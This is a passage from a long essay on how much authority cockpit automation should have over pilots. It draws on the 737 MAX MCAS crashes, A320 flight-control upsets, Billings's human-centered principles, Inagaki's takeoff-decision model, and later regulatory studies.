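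Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and correct it without "exceptional piloting skill or strength". The NTSB pointed out in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the tailplane but not the other effects of a failed sensor. The test pilots therefore had one problem to solve, while the Lion Air crew also had a shaking column, conflicting instruments and a series of alerts. The trim problem stopped every time the captain pressed the switch, so it did not look like the continuous runaway that pilots train for.

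The assumption had some basis. The day before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They used the cutout switches and landed safely in Jakarta, although they had never heard of MCAS. But a third pilot was riding in the cockpit and could think about the problem while the other two flew. The crew's report to maintenance did not mention the stick shaker or the switches, so the next crew had little warning.

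After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to respond, so the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had instructions that the Lion Air crew had lacked. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed just after they took off from Addis Ababa, and MCAS activated. The crew used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. By then the tailplane was well out of position, and the aircraft was flying very fast because the engines were still at takeoff thrust. Air loads made the hand wheel too stiff to turn. The crew apparently switched the electric trim back on to get the nose up, and MCAS activated again. The aircraft crashed about six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard.

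The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB and the BEA agreed that it had played a central part, but complained that the Ethiopian report said too little about the crew's failure to control speed and thrust. Reducing thrust would have helped. But if a design needs pilots to identify an unfamiliar failure, manage their speed and use the right switches within a minute or two of takeoff, some crew will eventually miss a step. In December 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly.

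### Which principles MCAS broke

Boeing had a reputation for giving pilots final authority. James Albright, a pilot and writer on aviation who admires Boeing, described the dismay of learning that the company had given some supremacy to the computers. Pilots still formally kept their authority, because MCAS was not a hard limit and a crew could trim against it or switch it off.

That authority was of little use without the conditions Billings thought command depended on. The pilots were not informed, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. They could not monitor it, because no light or message showed that it was active. Boeing had intended every MAX to have an alert for disagreement between the two sensors, but because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. MCAS was also unpredictable to 737 pilots, who would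 have expected pulling back on the column to stop the trim.

MCAS also failed Billings's broader test, because one faulty sensor could make it put an aircraft into a state that two trained crews did not recover from.

### The redesign

The MAX was grounded from March 2019 until November 2020, when the FAA issued a directive requiring a set of changes. The new software compares the two sensors and, if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, switches off MCAS and the rest of the speed trim system for the remainder of the flight. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can no longer move the tailplane farther than a pilot can counter with the column alone. The two flight control computers also check each other. Boeing made the sensor disagreement alert work on every aircraft and described MCAS in the manuals, and pilots had to train for these failures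 in a simulator.

The limit on how far MCAS can move the stabilizer is probably the most valuable of these changes. Comparing the sensors makes a false activation much less likely, but the limit means that pilots should survive one that still occurs, even if they don't know what caused it.

With only two sensors, the software can detect that they disagree but not which of them is wrong, so it has to stop operating. Boeing later agreed with the European regulator to develop a third, calculated source of angle of attack. An Airbus has three sensors and can usually reject a bad one by comparing it with the other two, though this fails if two go wrong together. In November 2014, two of the three sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar angles as it climbed out of Bilbao. The computers rejected the one correct sensor, and the angle of attack protection pushed the nose down. The aircraft descended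 at up to 4,000 feet per minute and lost about 4,000 feet. The crew stopped the descent by holding the stick back, and later switched off part of the air data system, which put the aircraft into alternate law and removed the protection.

### The A320 fleet in 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancun to Newark, pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes NTSB records, puts the altitude loss at about 100 feet. Even so, 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

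The autopilot stayed on throughout. The BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* reports that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably happened as control passed from one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) to another. ELACs turn pitch and roll commands into movements of the control surfaces. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* records that JetBlue told the FAA the second of the aircraft's two ELACs was at fault.

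On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls needed. The problem affected ELACs running software version L104. European and US regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify those computers before the next passenger flight, in most cases by restoring the previous version. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* puts the total at about 6,000 aircraft, with about three hours of work on each. Within days, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*, fewer than 100 still needed the change.

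Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight, so an update intended to strengthen the protection seems to have introduced a new way for it to fail. Because the defect was in software, it put thousands of aircraft at risk at once, but airlines were also able to remove it from nearly all of them over a weekend.

The explanation remains uncertain. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes how a high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory or processor. Aircraft computers normally cope because several channels make the same calculation and outvote any channel with an error. Critical software may also keep three copies of important data. Daniels, an engineer who has worked on safety-critical software for nearly 45 years, suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not check. He calls this a guess,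 and he was surprised that the trouble appeared so soon after the software's release.

AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's maker, Thales, cite the BEA's notice because it mentions the switch between computers but not radiation. Both explanations could be true, since radiation could have corrupted data in one computer and caused the switch.

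The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) replaced its emergency order in July 2026 with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). The directive keeps the ban on L104 in the affected configurations, allows later versions that Airbus has approved, and still calls the malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". The worst case it describes is an elevator movement violent enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength, which the A320's load limits are meant to prevent.

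### What made the difference

| Flight | What went wrong | What the automation did | What the crew could do | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | One of three data units sent intermittent false angles | Pitched the nose down twice, briefly | Pull back and wait; switch off the unit, if they could identify it | 0 |
| Air France 447 | Airspeed readings failed for about a minute | Disconnected the autopilot and withdrew the hard limits | Fly by hand without stalling | 228 |
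| Lion Air 610 | One sensor read too high throughout | Trimmed the nose down repeatedly | Trim back, then use the cutout switches | 189 |
| Ethiopian 302 | One sensor read too high throughout | Trimmed the nose down repeatedly | Reduce thrust, trim back, then use the cutout switches | 157 |
| JetBlue 1230 | One flight control computer malfunctioned, perhaps from corrupted data | Pitched the nose down once, then corrected it | Nothing in the time available | 0 |

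The type of limit does not explain these outcomes. On Qantas 72, the computers completely overrode the captain for about two seconds, which is what critics of hard limits fear, but everyone survived. The two MAX flights killed everyone aboard even though the pilots could oppose the automation at every moment. Height explains some of the difference, because the A330 was at 37,000 feet and the MAX crews had only a few thousand. But MCAS also pushed the nose down repeatedly. Lion Air's crew fought it for several minutes, and more height would have given them more time but would not have stopped MCAS from activating.

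Redundant sensors make such failures less common. The A330 and A340 flew 28 million hours with one upset like the Qantas one, while the MAX had two fatal crashes in fewer than a million flights. Redundancy works less well against a fault that affects several sensors at once, such as the ice on Air France 447 and at Bilbao, or against an error in the logic that compares their readings.

Pilots must be told about a function if they are to command it in Billings's sense, but these accidents suggest that telling them affects survival less than one might expect. The Lion Air crew who landed safely did not know that MCAS existed. The Ethiopian crew had Boeing's instructions and followed the most important of them, but still crashed. Disclosure would probably still have saved Flight 610, whose captain held the aircraft level for minutes and needed only to know which switches to use.

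An off switch also has to leave the pilots with an aircraft they can control. The MAX's switches disabled the electric trim along with MCAS, so the Ethiopian crew had to choose between a manual trim wheel they could not turn and electric trim that let MCAS push the nose down. On Qantas 72, the right button was overhead, but the crew had no indication that they should press it.

The survivable upsets differ from the fatal MCAS failures most clearly in how much the automation could do before the crew had worked out what was happening. The false commands on Qantas 72 and JetBlue 1230 stopped within seconds. At Bilbao, the command persisted, but the pilot could counter it with the stick. MCAS's command persisted and grew until the pilots were not strong enough to counter it. Five or six cases cannot prove a general rule, but this pattern is consistent with Billings's requirement that people be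 able to manage whatever state a failure leaves behind, and with the way Boeing and the FAA redesigned MCAS.

Air France 447 shows the danger of meeting that requirement by switching protection off. When its data became unreliable, the automation stopped acting. The aircraft was still flyable, but flying it required training the pilots had not had. The redesigned MAX carries the same risk on a smaller scale. When its sensors disagree, the crew loses a correction to the feel of the column, whereas the Air France crew lost the autopilot, the hard limits and their airspeed readings within a few seconds.

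## When may the automation overrule or replace the pilot?

The MCAS accidents are a reason to limit automation's authority, but pilots sometimes act too late, do the wrong thing or cannot act at all. Billings allowed for this in the 1991 memorandum, where he wrote that automation should assume command only in situations defined in advance, and that the pilot must then be able to countermand it easily.

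Airlines already accepted one exception, leaving the approach to the automation when the cloud base was below 200 feet and the visibility under half a mile, because pilots might not see well enough to land safely. Billings also thought designers had to automate tasks that might be too urgent for people to do effectively. He expected the warning systems for terrain, traffic and windshear to gain the power to act on their own. He asked whether the industry should permit this, but left the question open.

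His two conditions are harder to meet than they look. Designers would have to define the situation in advance, and Billings doubted they had that kind of foresight. The emergencies that best justify a takeover also leave the pilot little time to countermand it.

### Questioning a dangerous command

A computer can also ask the pilot to confirm a command before carrying it out, as Billings wanted for irreversible actions. A pilot who depressurizes the cabin by hand may be clearing smoke but is more likely making a mistake. Billings thought that shutting both fuel valves of a twin-engine aircraft in flight was almost certainly a mistake. In 1987, the captain of a Delta Boeing 767 climbing out of Los Angeles meant to use the engine control switches but shut off the fuel to both engines. The crew restarted them a few hundred feet above the Pacific.

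To question the right actions, the computer must infer what the pilot is trying to do. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes a method that researchers had developed for this. The computer compares each action with a set of scripts for known procedures. If none fits, it looks for a plan that would explain the action and serve a known goal. It passes anything still unexplained to an error monitor. Closing one fuel valve after a fire warning would match a script, but closing both valves just after takeoff, with both engines running normally, would not.

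In one place, Billings went further and listed software that forbids certain actions under specified conditions as one way to make a cockpit resist error. This sets a hard limit on pilots' decisions rather than on the flight path, and it is hard to reconcile with his guideline that pilots must be able to depart from normal practice when necessary.

The question of fuel switches became urgent again on 12 June 2025, when Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed about half a minute after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. According to The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026), investigators reported that the fuel control switches had moved to CUTOFF and the engines had lost power. The crew tried to restart the engines, but the aircraft was already too low.

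On 29 July 2026, the Indian government told Parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the switches' locking mechanism, as IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) reports. *Air India Crash* (2026), a fuller version of the story, adds that the manufacturer's facility in Seattle was still examining the thrust control module and that the final report was nearly ready. That report had not appeared by 3 August, according to the German news report *Indien* (2026), and none of the findings so far establishes why the switches moved.

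Whether Billings's check would have saved Flight 171 depends on that missing explanation. A request for confirmation can catch a slip of the hand, and it could catch a false electrical signal if the fault did not affect the check too.

On other flights, making pilots confirm a fuel cutoff would delay an urgent engine restart. Boeing's procedure for a loss of thrust on both engines has the pilots move both fuel switches to CUTOFF and back to RUN, which resets the engines for a restart. Designers could require confirmation only when both engines are running normally, but this would put a computer and its sensors between the switch and the valve. A fault there could keep fuel flowing to a burning engine. Fuel switches are simple partly so that they still work when most other systems have failed.

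### Stop or go?

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, made the most systematic case against always giving the pilot final authority. His example was the decision whether to abandon a takeoff, which pilots have always kept for themselves.

Before each takeoff, the crew calculates a decision speed called V1. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. At or above V1, there may not be enough runway left to stop, so the pilot should continue the takeoff, climb on the remaining power and return to land. According to Inagaki, the pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide and begin to close the throttles.

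Even a short hesitation at that speed adds to the runway needed to stop. If V1 is 140 knots and the aircraft is gaining 4 knots a second, a pilot who starts braking two seconds after V1 has used nearly 150 metres more runway, is travelling at 148 knots and needs about 12 per cent more braking distance than at V1.

Inagaki's model makes three assumptions:

- The sensor that detects an engine failure sometimes gives a false alert.
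- The pilot may misread the situation, or be unable to say whether the alert is true. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms like those of a failed engine.
- Wrong decisions and late decisions both have costs, which vary with the circumstances.

He then calculated the expected loss, given an alert, when the pilot has authority and when the computer has it. Under these assumptions, he proved that neither should always have authority. The pilot should have it when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate because the alert is hard to judge. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

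The result contradicts the command principle without assuming a perfect computer. The computer can be wrong fairly often and still do better than a pilot who makes the right decision too late. But the proof shows only that such situations exist in the model. To apply it to a real aircraft, a manufacturer would need good estimates of how often sensors and pilots are wrong, and of how much harm each mistake does. The computer would also need data on more than the engine. If a computer had acted on the false stall warning at Denver in 1976, it would have made the crew's mistake sooner.

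Inagaki examined a way to leave the decision with the pilot by improving the display. The displays he described showed that an engine had failed, and the pilot had to work out whether that meant "stop" (before V1) or "go" (after it). A display that showed "Go" or "Abort" would remove that step. But in his experiments with Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between person and machine.

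Other laboratory studies that Inagaki reviews gave more mixed results. In one, people managed resources more efficiently when they decided when to use the automation. In another, where the workload could change abruptly, the computer was better at deciding this. Tired people were less likely to turn on automation that would have helped them, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on the pilot to ask for help. The participants were volunteers doing several tasks at once at a desk, so the findings are only suggestive about airline crews. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, acknowledged that people might not accept automation that could take authority from them, even if it made the system safer.

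### Warning or acting

Most cockpit devices that detect a hazard only warn the pilot. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared warning with acting, using the example of a car whose driver has not braked for a slowing vehicle ahead. A warning prevents the accident only if the computer detects the danger, the computer detects that the driver is not reacting, and the driver then responds. Automatic braking requires only the first two conditions. If the probabilities of the three conditions were 0.95, 0.98 and 0.8, for instance, a warning would prevent about 74 per cent of the accidents and automatic braking about 93 per cent.

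The same errors cause false warnings and false interventions equally often, but the interventions do more harm. A car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind. The computer can reduce such errors by waiting for more data, but it can wait longer before acting automatically than before issuing a warning, because a late warning leaves the driver no time to respond.

A simple rule shows how these considerations combine. It is illustrative, and much cruder than Inagaki's model. The automation should act without consent if

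h·d·L > (1 − h)·F

where h is the chance that the hazard is real, d is the chance that the pilot will act too late even after a warning, L is the loss that acting would avert, and F is the harm of a needless intervention. The left side is the expected benefit of acting and the right side is the expected harm.

Take d = 0.3, L = 100 and F = 5. If the hazard is 90 per cent likely to be real, the benefit is 27 and the harm 0.5, so the automation should act. If it is only 10 per cent likely, the benefit is 3 and the harm 4.5, so it should leave the decision to the pilot. The two sides are equal when h is F/(dL + F), or about 14 per cent here. That threshold moves a long way as the circumstances change:

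| Circumstances | d | L | F | Act if h is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.3 | 100 | 5 | 14% |
| The pilot has plenty of time | 0.03 | 100 | 5 | 63% |
| The pilot is unconscious | 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| A needless intervention could destroy the aircraft | 0.3 | 100 | 100 | 77% |

A warning device can be reliable enough to alert the pilot without being reliable enough to act on its own. In the earlier example of a rare hazard, only 9 per cent of alerts are real, and with the first row's figures the rule favours leaving the decision to the pilot. If designers cut the false alarms until half the alerts were real, the rule would favour letting the device act.

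Under this rule, letting the pilot override a needless intervention reduces F, so it becomes reasonable for the automation to act on weaker evidence. But a confused pilot may also override an intervention that was needed.

Its weakness is that the computer has to estimate h, and false sensor data can make a hazard look certain when there is none. The pilot's behaviour is also evidence, but a pilot who ignores an alert may be distracted, or may have looked out of the window and seen that the alert is wrong. A computer that treats every delay as a failure to cope will take over too often.

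Overruling the pilot is least controversial when the automation only finishes what the pilot is plainly trying to do. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, applied full thrust immediately after a terrain warning, but forgot that they had extended the speed brakes during the descent. The aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki thought the crash could have been avoided if the speed brakes had retracted automatically, and could hardly imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together. Automatic retraction would have overruled an old command in favour of a newer one, which even a firm believer in pilot authority could accept.

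### Fighters that pull up by themselves

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are concentrating on a target, have lost track of which way is up, or have fainted under high g-forces. Inagaki describes an automatic ground collision avoidance system that first warns the pilot to pull up. It takes control and flies the recovery only if the pilot doesn't pull hard enough. This puts it at level 6 on Sheridan's scale, where the person has a limited time to veto the machine's action.

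The US Air Force began fitting such a system to its F-16s in 2014. The computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain and takes control only when it is almost too late to recover. It rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot. The designers' first requirement was that the system do no harm, the second that it not get in the pilot's way, and the third that it prevent collisions.

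In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona fainted in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive at very high speed. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when the automatic recovery system pulled the aircraft out. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. Counting a pilot as saved means judging that he or she would otherwise have died, which is not difficult when the pilot is unconscious and seconds from the ground.

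The system's authority is easier to defend because it waits until the last moment to act. By then the hazard is almost certainly real, and a pilot who could have responded would probably have done so. The pilot can also cancel the recovery with a switch on the stick. The switch reduces safety only slightly, because an unconscious pilot cannot press it and a conscious one may have a good reason to. However, a disoriented pilot could cancel a necessary recovery.

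The design would not work unchanged on an airliner. An airliner cannot roll quickly or pull 5 g, so its computer would have to start the escape much earlier, when it would be less clear that the crew had missed the danger. A needless manoeuvre would also do more harm because passengers may not be strapped in, as the injuries on Qantas Flight 72 showed.

### Two instructions at once

Collision avoidance between airliners has become partly automatic. Since 2009 Airbus has offered a function, first on the A380, that lets the autopilot fly the climb or descent that the collision avoidance system calls for. The crew can disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. This is one of the changes Billings foresaw, and it meets both of his conditions. The autopilot should also respond promptly and climb or descend by the right amount, whereas a startled pilot may react late, or climb far more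 than necessary and approach a third aircraft.

Unlike terrain warning systems, the collision avoidance systems on two aircraft exchange signals, so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. Each crew's safety then depends on the other crew following its instruction.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was working alone at two screens, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the aircraft's collision avoidance systems issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew followed the system's instruction, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing that it contradicted the system's. Both aircraft were descending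 when they collided, killing all 71 people aboard, many of them children.

At Überlingen, the pilots and controllers had the authority Billings wanted for them, and no computer took control from anyone. The collision happened because the Tupolev's crew had to choose between instructions from the controller and from the collision-avoidance system, and their documents gave conflicting guidance on which to follow. The danger was already known, because two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided in January 2001 after a similar conflict. The International Civil Aviation Organization later made clear that pilots must follow the system even if a controller says otherwise.

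That rule gives the machine priority over the controller in a situation defined in advance, as Billings's exception allows. But his other condition, that the pilot can easily countermand the automation, has a different effect here because a countermand can endanger a second aircraft. A pilot who overrides a terrain manoeuvre mainly endangers their own aircraft, while a pilot who does the opposite of a collision avoidance instruction may also undo the other aircraft's escape. The case for following the instruction is therefore stronger than in most emergencies. It is not absolute, because the other crew may not follow theirs, and later versions of the software are better at reversing an instruction when that happens.

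The Überlingen collision also supports Billings's principle that each element of the system must know the others' intent. The controller had no display of the collision-avoidance instructions the crews had received. If he had known about them, he would have had good reason to stop repeating his own instruction.

A pilot's inputs and the automation's can also conflict. In 1994, a pilot landing a China Airlines Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected the mode for breaking off an approach. He kept trying to land and pushed the control column forward. According to Inagaki, the autopilot treated his push as a disturbance and countered it with a stronger command to climb. The aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Pushing on the controls is the most natural way for a pilot to override the autopilot, but in that mode it did not disconnect the autopilot.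 The override was not easy, because it depended on the pilot remembering a special procedure.

### An aircraft that lands itself

Garmin's emergency Autoland replaces the pilot for the rest of the flight. Garmin, a maker of navigation equipment, introduced it in 2019 for small aircraft that often have only one pilot. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it can also start itself if the pilot seems unable to fly. It chooses an airport, radios its actions to controllers, flies the approach, lands and stops on the runway. According to King Air Magazine, more than 1,700 aircraft have it.

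Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland passes first real world test* puts the aircraft at 23,000 feet. At that height, a person without extra oxygen may have only minutes of useful consciousness. The pilots put on their masks, and Autoland activated itself. They were conscious and could have switched it off, but they left it on and monitored it because conditions were complicated. It landed them safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

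The system landed the aircraft successfully and was useful to the crew, but the landing did not test the case Garmin designed it for, an incapacitated pilot. The system's automatic radio calls reported "pilot incapacitation", according to Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*, but the aircraft's operator said neither pilot was incapacitated.

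Autoland did no harm because the pilots could overrule it. Once they had their masks on, they were in effect using management by exception, since both were watching Autoland and could take over at any time. Had it started needlessly on an ordinary flight, the crew could have cancelled it and apologised to the controllers. When the pilot is unconscious, the alternative to Autoland is nearly always a crash. With d close to 1 and F small, Autoland is about the easiest kind of takeover to justify.

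### When the pilot is the hazard

On 24 March 2015, Germanwings Flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, was cruising at 38,000 feet when the captain left the cockpit. The copilot kept the door locked and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The aircraft descended for about ten minutes and hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The BEA concluded that the copilot had crashed it deliberately.

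The A320's hard limits made no difference, because a steady descent at a permitted speed is well within the flight envelope. The terrain warnings sounded, but they help only if the pilot wants to avoid the ground. A request for confirmation would not have helped either, because the pilot could have confirmed.

Billings had written a guideline that fits the case, though he was thinking about mistakes. He said control automation should not be able to fly an aircraft into the ground without explicit instructions from the pilot, "and possibly not then." An autopilot with a terrain map could reject a command to descend to 100 feet over the Alps. This would restrict pilots little, because none of them needs the autopilot for such a descent. It would stop a careless entry like the one that probably led to the crash at Bangalore, but not a determined pilot, who could disconnect the autopilot and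 push the nose down by hand.

Only a takeover that the pilot could not cancel would stop a pilot who intends to crash, and it would violate Billings's condition that the pilot must be able to countermand the machine. The system would also have to distinguish such a pilot from one with a good reason to descend. Terrain warnings sounded on US Airways Flight 1549 as its captain descended towards the Hudson. A computer programmed to avoid the surface without exception would have tried to climb with no working engines. Adding an exception for failed engines would let a malicious pilot disable the protection by shutting the engines down.

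Such a system would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot deliberately crashes one airliner flight in 30 million. If the system prevented all of these crashes but caused one crash in 30 million flights itself, the total number of crashes would stay the same. Upsets as rare as the one on Qantas Flight 72 would be too frequent by that standard if each ended in a crash.

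After the Germanwings crash, European regulators recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times. Many airlines adopted the practice, though the regulators later relaxed the advice. The original recommendation was close to Billings's view that people should have final responsibility for monitoring one another. A second person in the cockpit can notice a problem, open the door and call for help, though a flight attendant might not be able to stop a pilot who was determined to crash. In an airliner with only one pilot, another crew member would have to sit in whenever that pilot might be a danger, or the automation or someone on the ground would have to monitor the pilot instead.

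## Did the principles change how cockpits are designed and approved?

No manufacturer or regulator had to follow the advice in Billings's memorandum. Its effect is easy to overestimate because many people in aviation had reached similar views by 1991. By then, Airbus had been delivering A320s with hard limits for three years and Boeing was already designing the 777, so the memorandum did not create the split between them. Two Boeing engineers, Delmar Fadden and Harry Stoll, reviewed Billings's draft, and Billings took part of his classification of automation from Fadden. Boeing may therefore have influenced Billings as much as he influenced Boeing.

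Airlines were also writing their own automation philosophies. Delta Air Lines had one by 1990, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) reprinted it alongside Wiener and Curry's guidelines in a 1992 digest, *Operational Implications of Automation in Advanced Technology Flight Decks*. The digest criticised the technology-centred approach, in which manufacturers add each device when it becomes available, and called for automation "to supplement, not to supplant" human control. Its position resembles Billings's, but ICAO's main adviser was Earl Wiener, and the other sources credited in the introduction dated from 1988. The digest is therefore better evidence that researchers around NASA agreed with one another than that ICAO had adopted Billings's scheme. It also left design and certification to a later volume.

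### Who borrowed from Billings

The 2005 pages of ICAO's *Human Factors Training Manual* cite Billings and repeat much of his reasoning almost word for word. The manual gives controllers the same standing as pilots. It adds that if computers make the decisions, someone will have to work out the operator's share of the liability, and that worrying about this will affect how the operator works. ICAO concluded that people should never be liable for a machine's wrong decision unless they had full command of the machine.

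The manual also argues that a manufacturer pays for good design once, while an airline pays every day to train its crews around a bad one. This is persuasive about the total cost, but it also explains why bad designs survive, since the manufacturer saves the money and its customers pay for the training.

In *Flight to the Future* (1997), the National Research Council took Billings's definition of human-centered automation as a starting point for air traffic control but doubted that people should always have final authority. In 1998, its panel recommended that the level of automation depend on risk. Computers could choose and carry out actions in tasks with little uncertainty or danger, but should normally only suggest actions in riskier ones. Inagaki's analysis of takeoffs instead gives the computer authority when the danger is greatest. The two positions are compatible if authority depends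 on the time available, because a controller often has minutes to consider a suggestion and a pilot near V1 has about a second.

The FAA applied the principles most strictly to equipment it buys for itself. Its 1996 human factors design guide and the 2003 design standard that replaced it cover systems for air traffic control and maintenance. The standard cites Billings's book and turns the command principle into a requirement that automation must not remove the user from the command role. The FAA can write this requirement into a contract when it is the customer, but it can reject an airliner's cockpit only for breaking a regulation.

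The FAA has a separate guide for cockpits, which the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, helped to write. According to the Volpe Center's *Composing the Go-To Human Factors Guide for Flight Deck Enhancements* (2017), FAA staff check whether new equipment supports the crew's tasks and decisions before approving it. The guide gathers existing rules and research in one place and adds no requirements.

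NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia developed the idea furthest, for a supersonic airliner called the High Speed Civil Transport. In *Review of High Speed Civil Transport (HSCT) Flight Deck Design and Integration*, William Rogers (1997) described how the team first identified requirements and human-centered principles, then developed and tested guidelines to meet them. He and Kathy Abbott of Langley had reviewed Billings's draft. The Langley philosophy treated pilots as commanders, team members, individual operators and people who have to sit in a cockpit for hours. Billings's chain of principles mostly concerns their role as commanders.

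Boeing's engineers had similar ideas. In *Toward a Flight Deck Automation Philosophy for the Boeing High Speed Civil Transport*, Regal and Braune argued that only human-centered automation would let a crew reach its full potential, though they did not offer a complete philosophy. NASA ended the programme in 1999 without building the aircraft, so nobody found out whether starting from principles would have produced a better cockpit.

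The nuclear case is even weaker evidence of adoption. *Development of a framework of human-centered automation for the nuclear industry* only proposed that the industry develop its own counterpart to Billings's framework, to guide designers and regulators of advanced reactors. The command principle would have needed to change because the industry automates its most urgent safety actions.

### What happened at Nagoya

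The crash of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya on 26 April 1994 did more than any of these documents to get regulators interested. The first officer was flying by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which breaks off a landing, and the extra thrust carried the aircraft above its path. The crew then engaged the autopilot, apparently to get back down, but it was in go-around mode and commanded a climb. The resulting conflict between the pilot's and autopilot's inputs caused the crash.

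The first officer's push on the column moved only the elevators, while the autopilot turned the whole tailplane the other way, almost to its limit. Rudisill explains that, as a protection, the designers had designed the autopilot to stay engaged after such a push in go-around mode at low altitude, so the crew may have believed they were flying by hand.

The crew eventually disconnected it, but the tailplane stayed where it was. As the speed fell, the aircraft's low-speed protection commanded full thrust. Because the engines hang below the wings, the thrust pushed the nose up further until the aircraft stalled.

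In 1991, an Airbus at Moscow had gone through extreme swings in pitch after a similar conflict between crew and autopilot, until the crew disconnected the autopilot and recovered. In 1993, Airbus offered airlines a modification that let pilots disconnect the autopilot by pushing on the column in go-around mode above 400 feet. The modification was not mandatory, and China Airlines planned to install it when the computers next needed repair.

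### The FAA's study of 1996

The FAA set up an investigative team in October 1994, according to FlightGlobal. Its members came from the FAA, NASA and the European authorities, with advisers from Ohio State and two other universities. The FAA's resulting report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), covered automated airliners from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker.

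The team read accident reports, incident reports and research, and interviewed manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions, but did no experiments. These sources can show that a problem exists on many aircraft, but not how often it occurs. The team defended the approach by pointing out that accidents are too rare to reveal a weakness in time. People had repeatedly told its members that a feature must be safe because it had not yet caused a crash.

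Mode awareness was the most widespread concern, and the team heard about it for every aircraft it studied. In some airliners, a pilot could use any of five modes to descend. The labels showing the active mode competed for attention with the larger displays of speed, height and attitude around them. On some aircraft, a button lit up when the pilot selected a mode, whether or not the mode was working. The team disagreed with a suggestion to simplify matters by hiding modes that last only a few seconds, because the aircraft might respond differently to the pilot during those seconds.

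The most important finding on authority was that some crews tried to engage the autopilot when something strange happened. Designers and regulators had assumed that pilots would switch the automation off. At Nagoya the crew engaged the autopilot in the middle of the problem, and in 1995 the crew of a Romanian A310 tried to engage it as the aircraft rolled out of control near Bucharest. Some autopilots would also let the speed fall below the point where the stall warning sounds, although many pilots believed that an autopilot would never leave the normal flight envelope.

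The team asked that crews learn exactly what each protection does and when it is unavailable, but it did not choose between hard and soft limits. It also did not settle the arguments about Airbus's unlinked sidesticks and stationary thrust levers, because it found neither good data nor agreement on what feedback pilots need.

It was more critical of how regulators approved cockpits. The rules covered crew workload but barely addressed whether a design would lead people into mistakes. During the A320's certification, before the Strasbourg crash, someone pointed out that the aircraft displayed descent angle and descent rate in similar ways. The people responsible decided that other displays and good procedures would make up for it. Manufacturers could also argue that a feature was acceptable because regulators had approved it before.

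Hansard (1997), the record of the British Parliament, counts 51 recommendations. Billings influenced the team, which thanked him for his help and opened its chapter on design with his definition. But its members also recognized the definition's limits, writing that it was "relatively easy to get agreement that automation should be human-centered" and much harder to agree on how to achieve it.

Abbott, who co-wrote the report, then moved from advising to writing rules. She has led the FAA's work on putting human factors into regulations and policy since 1996, according to *Kathy Abbott, PhD, FRAeS*, a biography from IAWA, an association for women in aviation. The role put her in a position to help turn ideas similar to Billings's into law, though she had criticised his draft in 1991.

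### What the rules now require

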